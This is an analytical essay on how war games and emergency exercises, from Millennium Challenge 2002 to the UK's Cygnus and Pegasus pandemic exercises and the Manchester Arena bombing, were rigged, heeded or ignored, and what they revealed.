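The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* argues that Van Riper had accurately predicted Iran's behaviour. Iranian units acted on orders given in advance, much as his had. But the most famous result of the 2002 exercise, the simulated sinking of much of the American fleet, did not recur. James Jackson wrote in June, in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series*, that American ships had a near-perfect record of stopping cruise missiles, drones and swarms of small boats. Weapons and tactics had changed greatly in 24 years, so his account does not show what would have happened in 2002.

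Iran was more successful at keeping merchant ships away. It closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March, and three months into the war commercial traffic was below a tenth of its earlier level. In 2002, Red had planned to lay mines and fire missiles from unidentified merchant ships during the 17 days before the main exercise. The organisers skipped those days and placed Blue's forces in the Gulf unharmed, so they lost a chance to study how an enemy might make the area too dangerous to enter. That turned out to be a more lasting problem than the sinking of a fleet.

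### Who benefits from each artificiality?

Most exercises contain some of the artificialities found in Millennium Challenge, although the beneficiaries vary.

| Artificiality | Example from Millennium Challenge | Who tends to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice given in advance | Red could fire ballistic missiles only at set times | Defenders, and managers whose night or weekend cover is thin |
| Compressed time | Play skipped the 17 days in which Red planned to attack arriving forces | Organisations that would run short of people or supplies in a long crisis |
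| Communications that always work | Every participant received the same hardware and software | The sponsors of the system, and agencies whose own equipment is incompatible |
| Absent decision-makers | Civilian officials had other duties, so the organisers restrained Red's political deception for two days | The absentees, whom nobody can see hesitate or disagree |
| A restrained opponent | Red could not use chemical weapons or keep its air defences hidden | Defenders, and the authors of the plan they are following |
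| An ending fixed beforehand | Two islands surrendered on the organisers' orders | Organisers and sponsors who have promised a success |

These artificial conditions can also hurt the side the organisers want to win. Kernan complained that Van Riper knew exactly when certain operations had to happen because the aircraft were available only briefly. Lack of time also forced Blue into a riskier raid than its commander wanted.

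It is therefore worth checking which distortions the organisers correct. In Millennium Challenge, a faulty simulation helped Red inflict losses, and the organisers quickly reversed most of them. Van Riper records no similar correction when Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned even if the first batch of 50 had arrived a year early.

### Why organisers avoid visible failure

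These events can be explained without a conspiracy. Red's chief of staff had to choose between orders from Van Riper, a retired general, and orders from his own boss. Van Riper said he stepped down partly to spare him that choice.

Money and reputation were at stake too. Joint Forces Command was only three years old. Cash said the services had paid attention once they heard political leaders say that such experiments would affect budgets. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had visited the command to endorse the exercise, and Kernan had called it the key to military transformation. DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* reported that he expected some of what was being tested to fail but most to work. After these statements, it would have been embarrassing to announce that the fleet had sunk in the first week and the landing was cancelled.

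The command also evaluated its own work. Cash's directorate developed the concepts and designed the experiment, and the command assembled a team of about 200 people to assess the results. GAO's *Military Transformation* (2002), an audit published that August, called for better management of the joint experimentation programme. A reader who claimed to have worked in the directorate commented on the Fabius Maximus post that the directorate had a nine-figure budget, little outside oversight and few firm deadlines. The comment is weak evidence, but it fits the structure Cash described.

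The penalty for failure may be smaller than organisers fear. Bell, who lost the fleet, openly called it a disaster from which everyone had learned, and soon became a four-star general. Hiding failure can do far more harm than admitting it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), Japanese officers rehearsing the Battle of Midway lost several carriers in their war game, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors, and Japan went on to lose four carriers in the real battle.

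The sociologist Lee Clarke offered a broader explanation in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Organisations have to write plans for disasters they have little idea how to control, such as huge oil spills or nuclear war. Clarke called many of these plans "fantasy documents", because their main function is to persuade the public, regulators and often the organisation itself that someone is in control. Many of the planners believe what they write.

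An exercise can make such a plan more persuasive because the plan appears to have worked. Clarke's argument applies best where there is little experience to check a plan against. The US military knew a great deal about landing troops, but it had never tested the new concepts on this scale. Governments have even less experience of crises caused by AI. Still, not every reassuring plan is a fantasy, since plans that work are reassuring too.

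### When restarts are legitimate

Restarts and limits are often sensible in training. A pilot who crashes a flight simulator in the first minute should get another attempt. After the ships returned, Bell's team applied what it had learned and fended off Red's later attacks, which is how training should work. Naval Gazing (2018) argues that it would have been stupid not to reset the exercise, because the victory depended on faults in the simulation. Zenko made a similar point to Jones, saying that the command had to run a very complicated event and that refloating the fleet was justified if the event required it.

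Van Riper concluded that Millennium Challenge could be presented only as a training exercise that had perhaps helped develop some procedures. The organisers could have refloated the ships for the landing and reported the first battle as a separate result. They could also have repeated that battle in simulation with the fleet farther out. Kernan said he would prefer to test concepts in simulation in future, because a simulation can be stopped and rerun without wasting soldiers' time.

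### How to recognise an exercise that nobody could fail

Outsiders rarely see a control team's messages, but they can often find out how the organisers defined success. The analysis plan for Millennium Challenge defined it as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, so every result short of abandoning the concept would have counted as success.

The timetable can also suggest that an exercise's outcome was fixed in advance. If troops must land at a set hour and can do so only after a victory at sea, the organisers cannot accept a defeat at sea. Likewise, if a cyber exercise has to end with a minister announcing that services are back, the organisers cannot let the recovery fail. A fixed ending is harmless if the organisers disclose it and draw no conclusions from it.

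Rule changes during play deserve attention, particularly if they follow one side's setbacks and always help that side. An honest report would list these changes, give both the original result and the control team's ruling, and include the opposing commander's account. Joint Forces Command described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful", and Van Riper's report did not become public for 22 years. Outsiders cannot compare original results with rulings when organisers publish no performance results, as with Cyber Storm.

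Finally, an outsider can ask what result would have led the organisers to reject or delay the plan. Cash said some concepts had ended up in a pile of good ideas that didn't make it. An organiser who says this should be able to name one such concept and the exercise in which it failed.

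## Pandemic exercises before and after COVID-19

British officials who rehearsed an influenza pandemic in October 2016 were much franker than the organisers of Millennium Challenge, who scripted a victory. The officials concluded that the country's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. When COVID-19 reached the UK just over three years later, the country had still not finished acting on most of the exercise's lessons.

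The *Module 1 report* of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 (Hallett, 2024) examined British exercises from 2003 to 2018 and traced what officials did with the results. Its evidence is unusually good because the inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, can compel officials to hand over documents and testify.

### Alice and Cygnus

Two exercises in 2016 covered much of what went wrong in 2020. The first concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly disease caused, like COVID-19, by a coronavirus.

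| | Exercise Alice | Exercise Cygnus |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 February 2016 | 18 to 20 October 2016 |
| Format | Tabletop exercise | Players acted out four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre |
| Disease | MERS | Pandemic influenza |
| Scenario | Three hospital patients at first, then 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts | Week seven of a pandemic that affects up to half the population and causes 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths |
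| Players | Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England | More than 950 people from 13 government departments, the devolved administrations, health bodies, eight local resilience forums and six prisons |
| Results | 12 actions | 4 main conclusions and 22 detailed lessons |

Players in Alice found that the early response would depend on trained staff, hospital beds and enough personal protective equipment (PPE). They also asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They debated whether Britain should force people exposed to the virus into quarantine, perhaps in hotels, or ask them to isolate at home. The resulting actions included three that would have been useful in early 2020: developing a test that laboratories could scale up, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and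 self-isolation.

Cygnus showed that hospitals, social care and the services that deal with deaths could not find enough extra capacity. Players relied on memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 and 2010 instead of the written plans. The NHS intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a lot of support to receive them. In spring 2020, hospitals did discharge thousands of patients into care homes, many of them without a COVID-19 test.

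### Why officials did not finish the work

The Department of Health was supposed to assign the 12 actions from Alice to particular people or teams, but never did. Its most senior civil servant, Sir Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of them. It did not complete the briefing on South Korea or the quarantine plan. It had paused its work on East Asian quarantine methods to make room for other priorities, and that work was still paused in 2020.

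Hallett gives an overall count of incomplete lessons for Cygnus but not for Alice. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons were still incomplete in the UK, so officials had completed at most eight before the pandemic. Scotland had a separate programme, in which eight of the 22 lessons were incomplete when the pandemic began.

A committee of ministers discussed Cygnus in February 2017 and asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to deal with its lessons. The committee did not discuss the main conclusion, that the UK was not ready, and it never met again. The board was due to finish by early 2018 but fell behind. It held no meetings for a year from November 2018, and its first meeting after the pandemic began was on 23 January 2020. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, said that hearing about the board had reassured him that everything was in hand, which is much the same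 effect that Clarke's "fantasy documents" have.

Several witnesses blamed a shortage of staff. The government had moved people from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. This helps explain the board's lost year but not the earlier delays. In August 2017, the head of the government's emergencies secretariat had already warned that the programme lacked resources, and Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. Ministers argued that Yellowhammer had also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy and had learned more about its supply chains.

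Setting work aside was also normal. Since 2009, at least 32 emergencies had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities. Preparation for a rare disaster will usually be postponed when a more immediate emergency, such as a flood, occurs, unless someone protects the staff and money assigned to it.

Hallett also criticised officials for producing long documents instead of building the means to fight an outbreak, and for losing knowledge when people changed jobs. Secrecy made it harder for anyone else to help. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and first heard of Alice in autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would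 have changed local planning. Private care home providers could not learn from Cygnus either, although care capacity was one of its main concerns. Hallett calls the lack of openness only a possible cause of inaction.

Follow-up work from exercises was useful where officials completed it. After Exercise Cygnus, they drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. This is a clear example of work from an exercise being used in a real crisis, although the UK Government (2026) acknowledges that the draft lacked some of the powers needed.

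### Three separate failures

Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", although officials had not overlooked coronaviruses. Of the 14 main exercises in the Inquiry's list, six involved a coronavirus and six influenza. In Exercise Valverde in 2015, players faced a new coronavirus that had become an international emergency, but they practised only sharing laboratory samples between countries.

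Officials underestimated how large a coronavirus outbreak could be. They expected at most a few hundred cases, which specialists could contain, and assumed that a pandemic would be influenza. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, for example, England set up four treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total. No exercise combined a new disease with a pandemic-sized outbreak.

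Failing to act on correct findings was a separate problem that would also have done harm in an influenza pandemic. Players in Exercise Shipshape recommended a care homes strategy in 2003, after Britain's first case of SARS, another coronavirus disease. A Welsh exercise in 2014 raised doubts about whether private care homes had robust pandemic plans. Social care came up again in Cygnus in 2016, and plans to expand social care capacity were still incomplete in January 2020.

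Some important questions never came up. Cygnus began in week seven, so players had no chance to stop the virus early. None of the four nations rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Health officials did not combine the results of Alice and Cygnus to ask how the UK might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. The ministers who discussed Cygnus came close to this question when they asked for work on more radical ways to control transmission, but the board left that work out of its plan.

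Organisers also rarely considered who would suffer most. Two experts on health inequality reviewed 12 exercises for the Inquiry and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people, although the Welsh exercise in 2014 had led to a proposal for a group to identify them.

These failures need different remedies. More varied scenarios would have challenged the assumption about scale, and outside experts might have asked the missing questions. Another exercise would have done little for social care, because officials had known about that problem for years.

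### Crimson Contagion and Hurricane Pam

The United States had a similar warning much closer to the pandemic. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals took part in the main functional exercise in August.

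The New York Times published a draft of the after-action report in March 2020. It described confusion over whether HHS or FEMA was in charge, states that did not know how to request supplies, and shortages of protective equipment that American factories could not quickly fill. That month, the White House moved leadership of operations from HHS to FEMA, while states competed for masks and ventilators.

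Crimson Contagion is good evidence that an exercise can predict specific weaknesses. It is weaker evidence than Cygnus that officials ignored a warning, because they had only about five months between the main exercise and the first American case. They could have settled who was in charge in that time, but they could not have rebuilt an industry.

In July 2004, about 300 officials took part in Hurricane Pam, a FEMA-funded exercise to plan for a hurricane that would flood New Orleans and kill more than 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. Far fewer people died than in the scenario, but many thousands were stranded for days without enough food, water or transport. A Senate investigation found that officials had not finished the plans they began during Pam, and that FEMA had cancelled most of the follow-up sessions planned for early 2005 because it could not find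 money for travel. As with Cygnus, the scenario was close enough to the real event to be useful, but the follow-up work stalled.

### What a correct warning is worth

Players in Cygnus, Crimson Contagion and Pam all identified weaknesses that mattered in a real emergency soon afterwards. Hindsight makes this record look somewhat better than it was. Investigators search for warnings after they know what went wrong, and Cygnus alone produced 22 lessons, so a few were likely to seem prophetic. A fair test would also count the predicted problems that never appeared. But luck is unlikely to explain the findings on social care, which players reached independently in several exercises over 13 years.

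The exercises were much less successful at making the country ready. Hallett found that they and their reports had become ends in themselves. The exercises may have done harm if ministers took the existence of a follow-up programme to mean that the problems were under control.

It is also unclear how much better the UK would have done if officials had completed all the work. Hallett believes the country would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on past exercises and had a better system for running them. That is plausible, but fully implementing the lessons of Cygnus alone would have left the UK without mass testing or contact tracing, because Cygnus did not cover them.

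South Korea and Taiwan had built these capabilities after real outbreaks. South Korea expanded its laboratories and isolation beds after MERS, and Taiwan drew on its experience of SARS. British officials had discussed many of the same measures in exercises, but the UK had only one confirmed SARS case and no onward transmission. Governments may be more willing to spend money after a frightening outbreak than after an exercise.

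Real emergencies can also mislead people. Swine flu turned out to be mild for most patients, and Hallett thinks it gave British governments a false sense of security. In that respect, Cygnus gave officials better evidence than their most recent real pandemic had.

### Exercise Pegasus

The UK held its first national pandemic exercise since COVID-19 in autumn 2025. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) describes three main exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, which covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new disease. Live participation ended on 5 November, and the department planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026. The invented disease was an enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis.

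Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local resilience forums. Baroness Anderson, speaking for the government in a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), said each phase involved 6,000 professionals. The organisers also held focus groups and surveys with 2,000 members of the public. According to the Scottish Government, Shetland responded to scripted events that tested the effects of a pandemic on a remote community.

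Pegasus's scenario was a more important change than its size, since more than 5,000 people had already taken part in an influenza exercise called Winter Willow in 2007. The UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately chose a scenario unlike previous pandemics. The exercise began as the disease emerged, so players had to try to contain it, and they had no immediate access to vaccines or treatments. These choices address two of the earlier failures, which were narrow assumptions about disease and a lack of questions about stopping transmission.

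The government published early findings in March 2026, as part of a new pandemic strategy that replaced its 2011 influenza strategy. Several of them resemble findings from before COVID-19:

| Subject | Earlier exercise | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Shipshape (2003): clarify the roles of national and regional government | Decision-making roles and guidance need to be clearer, particularly for local bodies |
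| Testing | Alice (2016): plan how to scale up testing | Officials need to decide who gets tests while they are scarce |
| Social care | Cygnus (2016): not enough capacity to expand | Guidance on preventing infection needs to be clearer for care providers |
| Fit-testing of masks | Silver Swan, a Scottish series (2016): a recurring difficulty | Gaps in the ability to carry out fit tests |

When exercises keep finding problems with the same subject, the repetition can hide real progress. Before COVID-19 the UK had no system for mass testing. In Pegasus, players tried out a plan for developing, expanding and distributing tests, and discovered the next problem, deciding who gets the first tests, which matters only if there are tests to hand out.

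Fit-testing, which checks that a tight-fitting mask seals against the wearer's face, looks more like an unlearned lesson. The procedure is well understood, but Scotland had not finished its work on fit-testing when COVID-19 arrived, and exercise players found gaps again nine years after Silver Swan. The health department is now paying for an assessment of fit-testing capability. But the strategy schedules the work on raising fit-testing rates for 2027 to 2028, and the only commitment is to "explore" how to do it.

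According to the UK Government, participants also found that laboratories needed more everyday capacity and should be able to develop tests for more families of disease. Preparatory work on emergency powers proved valuable. The early findings contain no ratings or response times, so outsiders can't tell how badly any part of the response went.

The format also left out the relentlessness and exhaustion of a real pandemic, as Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, pointed out in the Lords. Pegasus took place on separate days with breaks of several weeks, which gave players time to recover and consult each other. Baroness Anderson replied that exercises were partly meant to make sure that processes were in place and people knew each other, and that focus groups had helped make Pegasus realistic. This is a reasonable defence of Pegasus as training, but focus groups cannot show how well a team makes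 decisions after two months without a proper rest.

Local bodies may struggle to keep what they gained. In the same debate, Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, said that local resilience forums now understood their roles better but lacked the money to retain the staff who had trained in Pegasus. Baroness Anderson mentioned £460 million for health and a pilot scheme for the forums, but did not promise them the multi-year funding he asked for. The strategy has about £1 billion for health protection in the current spending period, and later funding depends on future reviews. Competition for money and staff, which stalled the work after Cygnus, could therefore return.

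### Publishing the results

Hallett recommended that the UK hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the plans for it. She also wanted governments to publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan stating who would do what within six months of the exercise. Reports and plans would go into an online archive open to everyone involved in emergency planning, with exceptions for national security.

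The government has met part of this standard. The March 2026 strategy came out less than six months after the last main day of Pegasus. It assigns most actions to named departments and gives approximate dates, which is more than CISA's public reports on Cyber Storm do. In January, Baroness Anderson repeated a commitment to hold one major national exercise a year and publish the findings.

The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, according to the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to be out, more than a year after the main phases ended. The government did not need to wait for the recovery phase, planned for summer 2026, before publishing a full account of how players had handled containment. It can argue that the exercise was not over until that phase was complete, but if the phase ended by August as planned, the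 three months for publication ran out in November.

Publication would let councils and care homes use the findings, which they could not do after Cygnus, and would let outsiders check progress, though it would not guarantee action. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) already links to a public dashboard on the Inquiry's recommendations, which it updated in November 2026. A similar record for Pegasus would show whether departments had fixed the gaps in fit-testing or were still exploring them.

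### Polaris and international coordination

A national exercise such as Pegasus can show only part of the response to a disease that crosses borders. WHO has tried to rehearse the international part in a series called Polaris. In April 2025, health officials from more than 15 countries responded to a fictional virus in Polaris I. Polaris II, in April 2026, involved about 600 experts from 26 countries and included AI tools.

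The growth in numbers shows that governments find Polaris worth attending, but not that they would respond faster. One useful measure would be how long countries take to share samples of a new virus, because a laboratory cannot develop a reliable test without good information about the virus. Players in Valverde found in 2015 that sharing depended on complicated, improvised arrangements that could cause delays.

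Trying out AI tools in an exercise is sensible because staff should not be learning to use them during an outbreak. An exercise can also reveal practical problems, such as health ministry rules that forbid entering patient data. It provides weaker evidence that the tools would give good advice in a real pandemic, because invented data are usually tidier than the first reports of a new disease. Organisers could make the test harder by including false case reports, and could record whether players notice when an AI tool relies on them.

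## The 2017 Manchester bombing: did recent exercises improve the response?

Health services in Manchester rehearsed for a mass-casualty attack in late March 2017, less than two months before a suicide bomber struck the city on 22 May, whereas more than three years passed between Exercise Cygnus and the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of the people who took part in the Manchester exercises also responded to the bombing, using the plan they had practised, so researchers could ask them whether the exercises had helped.

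Their answers were mostly positive. But a public inquiry later concluded that the police, fire and ambulance services had performed badly at the scene, although they too had rehearsed for such an attack.

### Two exercises and an attack

The health service in England requires hospitals to test their communications every six months, hold a tabletop exercise every year and hold a major live exercise every three years. Exercises Elsa and Socrates also supported a plan that Greater Manchester was drafting. Under the plan, each hospital would take a set number of casualties of a known type, so that ambulance controllers would not have to ring round asking for beds.

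Elsa, the tabletop exercise, took place on 22 March and involved fictional casualties from two simultaneous incidents, including children and people with burns. Socrates ran in real time on 29 March, with casualties from a fictional bombing and gun attack at Manchester Airport. It used the Emergo Train System, a training kit in which movable symbols stand for patients, staff and vehicles.

The real bomb exploded at 10.31 p.m. in the City Room, the foyer of Manchester Arena, as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving a concert. It killed 22 people. Police estimated that 237 people were physically injured, 111 of whom needed hospital care (Manchester Arena Inquiry, 2022). The ambulance service activated the draft plan that night. Sir John Saunders, the retired judge who chaired the Inquiry, accepted that it "worked well", because casualties went to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries and staff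 were waiting for them.

### What health staff reported

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff online between August and December 2017. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had responded to the Manchester bombing and seven to two attacks in London that year. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The team also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders, 13 of whom had attended the Elsa exercise, the Socrates exercise or both.

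These are some of the survey results. A higher score is better, and the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

| Subject | Took part in an exercise | Did not | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Their own performance in the response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.514 |
| Command and coordination in their organisation | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.858 |
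| Communication inside their organisation | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.489 |
| Communication with other organisations | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.411 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% | 0.793 |

The team made 18 comparisons, and only the first row, on training, shows a statistically significant difference (F = 10.82, with 1 and 84 degrees of freedom). With 18 comparisons, about one would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. A common safeguard is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0028, and the training result is still significant at that level. The difference is fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. So the people who had been at an exercise very probably felt better prepared, but they did not rate their own performance, or their organisation's, significantly higher than their colleagues did.

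The two groups also differed on three questions about their hospitals' major incident plans. In the exercise group, 89 percent had practised their plan in the past three years, against 46 percent of the others, a difference to be expected almost by definition. Exercise participants were also more likely to report that the response had revealed limitations in the plan (86 against 64 percent) and to understand how these would be addressed (89 against 62 percent). But 79 percent of each group said they had followed the plan on the night.

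Asked directly whether an exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond, 24 of the 28 people who had attended Socrates said yes, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. Among those who had attended only one of the two, 19 out of 20 said yes for Socrates and two out of five for Elsa. This fits the idea that practice in real time prepares people better than discussion does. However, five people are too few to settle the matter, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most survey respondents had hands-on roles.

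The interviews are more persuasive than the averages because people described particular decisions. One interviewee had learned from the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and was certain that this changed which patients they chose for surgery. Another described treating injured parents and children together, which nobody had considered before the exercise. Staff had also found and fixed some basic problems with blood supplies in the weeks between Socrates and the attack. A third interviewee said managers would not have used the draft plan that night without the confidence they gained from Socrates.

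### How far up the four levels?

Skryabina and colleagues concluded that the exercises had been effective at all four levels of training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick's model, but the evidence gets weaker at the higher levels.

| Kirkpatrick level | Evidence from Manchester | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction: did participants value the training? | They said it was useful | Few, since participants are the best judges of their own opinions |
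| Learning: did they gain knowledge or skill? | They said they knew the plan and their roles better | Nobody tested them before and after |
| Behaviour: did they act differently? | Changes in surgery, the care of families and blood supply | The accounts are specific, but nobody checked them against hospital records |
| Results: did the system do better? | Hospitals received patients under a new plan that worked well | The plan might have worked without the exercises |

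Saunders independently confirmed that the plan had worked at the top level, but that does not show that practising it helped. The case that the exercises deserve some of the credit rests largely on interviewees' belief that nobody would have dared to use an untested draft.

The paper calls its findings "strong objective evidence" that training and service development through the exercises had enhanced the response. The word "objective" is hard to defend, because nearly all of the evidence was self-reported by participants about three to seven months after a traumatic night. Several said that changes prompted by the exercises had saved lives. They may be right, but the team did not compare deaths, complications or waiting times with what would have happened without those changes.

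Self-selection is also a problem. One interviewee said that some consultants had wanted to take part in the exercises and had then responded on the night of the bombing. Such keen people might have felt well prepared anyway. The two groups had similar average experience (8.6 and 9.4 years), which is reassuring, but the survey did not measure enthusiasm. People also chose whether to answer the survey, and those who believed that an exercise had saved lives had good reason to respond. Three of the five authors worked for the emergency response department of Public Health England, which had helped to test the plan, although none of them belonged to the teams that delivered the exercises.

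Other features of the study could have hidden a real benefit. Some staff who had missed the exercises told an interviewee they were glad to have had a colleague there who knew what to do. If a few trained people improve the work of everyone around them, comparing them with those same colleagues will understate the effect. The team also suggests that its four-point scale was too coarse to pick up differences between experienced staff, although some of the averages are above four, so it cannot have used that scale for every question. The lack of a difference in self-rated performance is therefore weak evidence against the exercises.

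The study is good evidence that the exercises gave hospital staff confidence and changed some of their decisions, but it does not show how much patients benefited.

### What went wrong at the Arena

Saunders judged the emergency services far more harshly, finding that their overall performance was "far below the standard it should have been" (quoted in Police Professional, *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*).

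The response started well, with armed police quickly establishing that there were no gunmen in the City Room and guarding its entrances. Paramedics should then have been able to reach the injured fast, but only one was in the room during the first 44 minutes, and only three went in to treat people there. They brought no stretchers, although the ambulances outside had some. Police officers, Arena staff and members of the public carried people down several flights of stairs on crowd barriers, tables and advertising boards. Only seven of the ambulance service's 319 vehicles could deploy immediately, according to HSJ's *Inquiry into Manchester Arena bombing calls for review of capacity*.

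Firefighters had suitable stretchers and the training to help, but they arrived more than two hours after the explosion. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* later called the service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective".

Much of the confusion began in the police control room. Inspector Dale Sexton, the force duty officer, was initially in command. After mistaken reports of gunshots, he declared Operation Plato, the prearranged response to terrorists moving around with guns, but he did not tell the ambulance and fire services. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022) reports that within 26 minutes of the explosion he was difficult to reach by phone. Greater Manchester Police did not declare a major incident until nearly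 1 a.m.

Under national principles called JESIP, commanders from the three emergency services should meet in one place and assess the risks together, but in Manchester they did not. The police commander in the City Room correctly believed it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection, but nobody from any of the services asked him.

Saunders concluded that John Atkinson, one of the people who died, would probably have survived if the response had been better. He found a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos could have been saved, and no possibility that the other 20 could have been.

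### Winchester Accord

Greater Manchester Police held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the attack, so a lack of exercises does not explain the failings in its response. The most revealing exercise was Winchester Accord in May 2016, which simulated an attack by gunmen and suicide bombers at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping mall.

The duty officer in that exercise was also overwhelmed, and fire and ambulance crews had to wait about 90 minutes before they could go in. Witnesses explained the delay differently. ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021) reports a fire service manager's evidence that a police inspector had refused the other services access. In Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*, another fire officer, Michael Lawlor, said that both services had been expecting a call from the police to meet and discuss the risks.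 The firearms commander got in touch only after the police exercise coordinator told him to. Both accounts may be accurate, since the inspector could have been turning crews away because nobody had agreed that they could enter.

Control teams use prompts like the coordinator's to keep an exercise moving, and this one let crews practise the rest of their work. But the delay would have been longer without it, so 90 minutes understates the problem. On the night of the bombing, there was no coordinator to tell the police to call the fire service.

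In July 2016, Exercise Sherman simulated an attack in the City Room itself. Dearden (2020), in *Manchester Arena bombing*, reports that the Inquiry's lawyer said all the issues from the exercises had arisen again, to some extent, on 22 May. Ng (2021), in *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*, reports that police inspectors visiting the force in 2016, about six months before the attack, also warned an assistant chief constable that the duty officer was likely to be overburdened and that this needed urgent attention.

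Lawlor and a colleague organised briefings for all three services in January and February 2017. These were sensible but could not reduce the number of tasks that fell to one inspector. Saunders called Winchester Accord a "significant missed opportunity". The officer in that exercise had worked from police headquarters instead of the usual control room, so the force had an excuse to blame the overload on the setting.

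Sexton disputed that he had been overwhelmed in the real attack. He told the Inquiry that he had deliberately kept the Plato declaration from the other services because he feared they would hold back their staff. If that were true, the failure would have come from distrust instead of overload, and the exercise would have been a poor guide to it. Saunders rejected this explanation and found that Sexton had overlooked the task because he "simply had too much to do".

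Before the attack, inspectors independently identified the same weakness that the warning about the duty officer had described and called it urgent, so the warning does not seem important only in hindsight.

### How both accounts can be true

The survey and the Inquiry mostly cover different people. Of the 86 survey respondents, 64 worked for hospital trusts and only five for an ambulance service. The survey did not include police officers or firefighters. The study therefore cannot show whether exercises improved the response in the City Room. It is not surprising that so many respondents thought the night had gone well, since most worked for hospitals, which received patients under a plan that worked.

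The hospital response was also easier to rehearse, because staff worked in their own buildings, under their own managers, and knew roughly how many patients to expect. At the Arena, commanders from separate organisations had to decide whether there was a gunman and how much danger they could ask their staff to face. Socrates included casualties at the scene, but participants moved them from an airport to a hospital as symbols and didn't have to get a paramedic past a police cordon.

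The two groups also differed in how quickly they corrected the problems the exercises had exposed. Staff could improve the blood supply within weeks because the problem was small and largely under their control. Relieving the duty officer would have required senior police to redesign a central role and find more people to share it. Researchers who study organisational learning call the first kind of change single-loop learning, which fixes a particular process, and the second double-loop learning, which questions the assumptions behind it. Skryabina and colleagues saw clear signs of single-loop learning among individuals in the health service, but double-loop learning was harder to find even there.

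Saunders also found that many of the non-specialists who responded knew little or nothing of the plans for responding to a terrorist attack. Training specialists is of limited use if non-specialists arrive first. He recommended that ordinary ambulance crews and the operators who send out fire engines take part in exercises with the other services.

Even where the rehearsed plan worked, the response as a whole could be slow. One young woman waited two hours on the floor of the railway station next to the Arena before an ambulance took her away, and she then needed a 14-hour operation. Saunders noted that Britain tries to prepare hospitals before patients leave the scene, while France tries to get patients to hospital as soon as possible. An exercise that tests how well people follow a plan does not show whether a different plan would be better.

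The emergency services fixed at least one problem quickly after the bombing. According to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service, the three services had a shared radio channel before the end of May 2017, and their control rooms tested it three times a day. The Winchester Accord exercise had exposed the lack of communication between them a year earlier.

### What other research has found

The Manchester study stands out mainly because there is so little other evidence. A 2017 scoping review, a broad survey of the literature, by Skryabina and other colleagues had pointed out the lack of evidence from real incidents. A 2004 review of mass-casualty training for hospital staff, led by Edbert Hsu of Johns Hopkins University, had found that drills seemed to help and that better evaluations were needed. The reviews from 2023 and 2025 discussed earlier suggest that better evaluations are still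 needed.

A few other exercises have taken place shortly before a similar emergency. On the morning of 13 November 2015, emergency doctors in Paris rehearsed their response to shootings at several sites, and that evening terrorists attacked the city. Skryabina and colleagues cite a medical account of that response, along with reports on a hurricane and on community clinics, but consider these studies mostly descriptive. The rehearsal may well have helped the doctors, but there was no similar group of doctors who had not practised, and no similar city, to compare them with.

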